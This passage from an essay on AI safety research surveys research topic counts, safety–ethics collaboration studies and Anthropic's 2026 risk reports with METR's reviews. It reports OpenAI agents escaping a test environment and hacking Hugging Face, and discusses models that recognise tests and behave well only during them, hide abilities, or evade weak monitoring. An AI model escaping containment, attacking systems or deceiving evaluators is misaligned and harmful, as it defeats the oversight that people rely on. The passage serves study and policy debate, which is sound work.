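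Thirty-one papers, or 39%, were about making better use of human feedback. Another 19 were about understanding what happens inside a model, 10 about robustness, and 9 about tests for dangerous abilities and similar evaluations. The remaining 11 covered all other subjects, including three papers on power-seeking and three on honesty. Only one was about building small models that deceive people or misbehave in similar ways, so that researchers can test remedies on them. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on limiting the damage from a model that is already misaligned, or on dangers that arise when AI systems interact.

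They attributed much of this to what companies gain from the research. Human-feedback training makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to insult a customer. They did not expect companies to become much more interested in deceptive test models or interactions between AI systems, and suggested that governments, philanthropists and universities might have to fund that work.

The 39% includes more than product improvement. Some of these papers dealt with scalable oversight, one of the five problems from 2016, for instance by having two models argue in front of a human judge. The companies may also have done research they did not publish, and a count of papers does not measure their importance. The gap in research on interacting systems looks more serious since the attack on Hugging Face.

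### Who writes with whom

Delaney and colleagues left out fairness, privacy and similar subjects, whose researchers usually call their field AI ethics. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics work together.

Researchers searched 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 for 216 keywords, used a language model to remove false matches, and kept 6,442 papers. They classed a paper as mixed if it contained keywords from both the safety list and the ethics list, and classed each author the same way based on all of that author's papers. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties were within either safety or ethics.

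The 83.1% figure covers fewer people than it appears to. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, Roytburg and Miller classed 51% as mixed. They also report that 73.5% of safety authors' ties and 68.2% of ethics authors' ties stay within their own group. These two percentages are consistent with the 83.1% if the calculation ignores mixed authors. For every 100 ties between a safety author and an ethics author, there would then be about 277 between two safety authors and 214 between two ethics authors, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, would be within a group. On this reading, specialists in one field seldom write with specialists in the other, but half of the regular authors have done some work that touches on both.

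Safety and ethics specialists collaborate within their own fields more than chance would predict. With 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, random pairing would have kept only about half of their ties within a field. Other results are less dramatic than the paper suggests. Roytburg and Miller call the links between the fields fragile because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between the two fields. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the general shape of the network.

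Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Words about racial disparity, injustice and ways to appeal a decision belonged almost entirely to the ethics papers, and words about catastrophic risk and hidden backdoors in models to the safety papers. Researchers in both fields worried about models that nobody can interpret, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance.

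Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the two sets of papers grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers became more like ethics papers. They caution that some of the recent change may come from AI writing tools, which make all papers sound more similar.

### The charge of crowding out present harms

Some critics argue that the separation hurts people whom AI already harms, many of them in marginalised groups, because concern about unlikely future disasters diverts money, talent and political attention from them. This complaint is about resources, unlike Raji and Dobbe's related one about real accidents.

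Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the boundaries of a field affect who gets funding and whom politicians consult as experts. If "AI safety" in practice means preventing catastrophes from future systems, a government setting up an AI safety body may not think to invite someone who studies biased hiring software. The safetywashing study found that three of its main bias benchmarks had low or negative correlations with capability, so companies that neglect bias cannot count on larger models to fix it.

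Counts of published work suggest the opposite. Roytburg and Miller found 2,959 ethics papers and 2,874 safety papers. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents that seven leading American and Chinese developers issued with their models between 2022 and 2025. Discrimination and hate speech were a main concern from the start, while weapons and cyberattacks received more attention only in the last two years. At the top AI conferences, false information and discrimination were the leading safety topics.

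Chalkidis and Søgaard found a different gap, in research on AI's effects on people's minds and mental health. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with these effects. They found two papers on addiction to AI and none on people losing skills because they rely on it. They suggest these harms get little study partly because the law barely addresses them, they are hard to detect in a single conversation, and the obvious remedy is to encourage customers to use the product less. If they are right, companies' interests have had more influence than fear of extinction on which present harms get attention.

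Their keyword search can show that a company mentioned discrimination, but not that it did anything about it. They also did not count papers on loss of control, so their figures cannot show whether that subject grew at the expense of others. The claim that alignment crowded out fairness is mostly about money and influence, and paper counts are a poor measure of either. Still, their findings make it hard to argue that alignment drove fairness out of research or company documents.

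### "Pacing the Frontier"

All these measurements cover published research, and most end in 2025 or earlier. The strongest evidence that the original concern survived inside companies is more recent.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and another company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman later said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust.

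A week after the disclosure, employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building the most advanced models and including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The next day, Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200.

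The statement is about AI that speeds up the development of better AI, which the San Juan conference had discussed as the "intelligence explosion". The 2015 letter had asked only for research, whereas these signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down. In an earlier open letter, employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for protection from retaliation if they spoke about serious risks (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*). OpenAI itself endorsed the later statement in 2026, in a message reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It said that AI development might one day accelerate so much "that the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement".

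However, the statement commits its signatories to little. As Mowshowitz notes, it does not ask for a slowdown now. It is also addressed to the government, so signatories could support it and keep training new models. Google and Meta alone employ far more people than signed. A copy of the first day's list, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), shows that 267 of the 1,134 signatories signed anonymously. Some of them may have feared their employers' reaction, even though their chief executives were saying similar things.

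The signatories had a good reason to turn to the government, because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. A conditional pause also already had expert support. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for how developers could stop together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that companies should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But in September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea, saying "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

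### Anthropic's risk report and its reviewers

Anthropic went further than a statement in October 2025, when it published a trial report on whether its models might act against people's interests and contribute to a catastrophe. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". Their co-author Holden Karnofsky had welcomed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* on behalf of Open Philanthropy nine years earlier. One of the internal reviewers, Daniel Ziegler, had trained GPT-2 on human feedback at OpenAI.

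Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes more than sixty pages to misalignment. It sets out a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A model that recognises tests could behave well only during them, as in Bostrom's "treacherous turn".

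Critch and Krueger's 2020 complaint hardly applies to a document like this, although it is a risk assessment, not a research agenda. The report also describes changes to daily work. Anthropic reviews a new model before its own staff can use it, monitors what models do inside the company, and runs some of them in isolated environments. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

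A company that assesses its own products has a stake in the result. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has begun to check such assessments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its trial study of the danger from AI agents used inside the companies, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October 2026. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples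 that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic let such criticism appear, which is some evidence that it takes the concern seriously. But the public learned of the criticism only because the company allowed it.

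If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, it will grow as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. METR, with much better access, then examined the part of the report on AI systems that do AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
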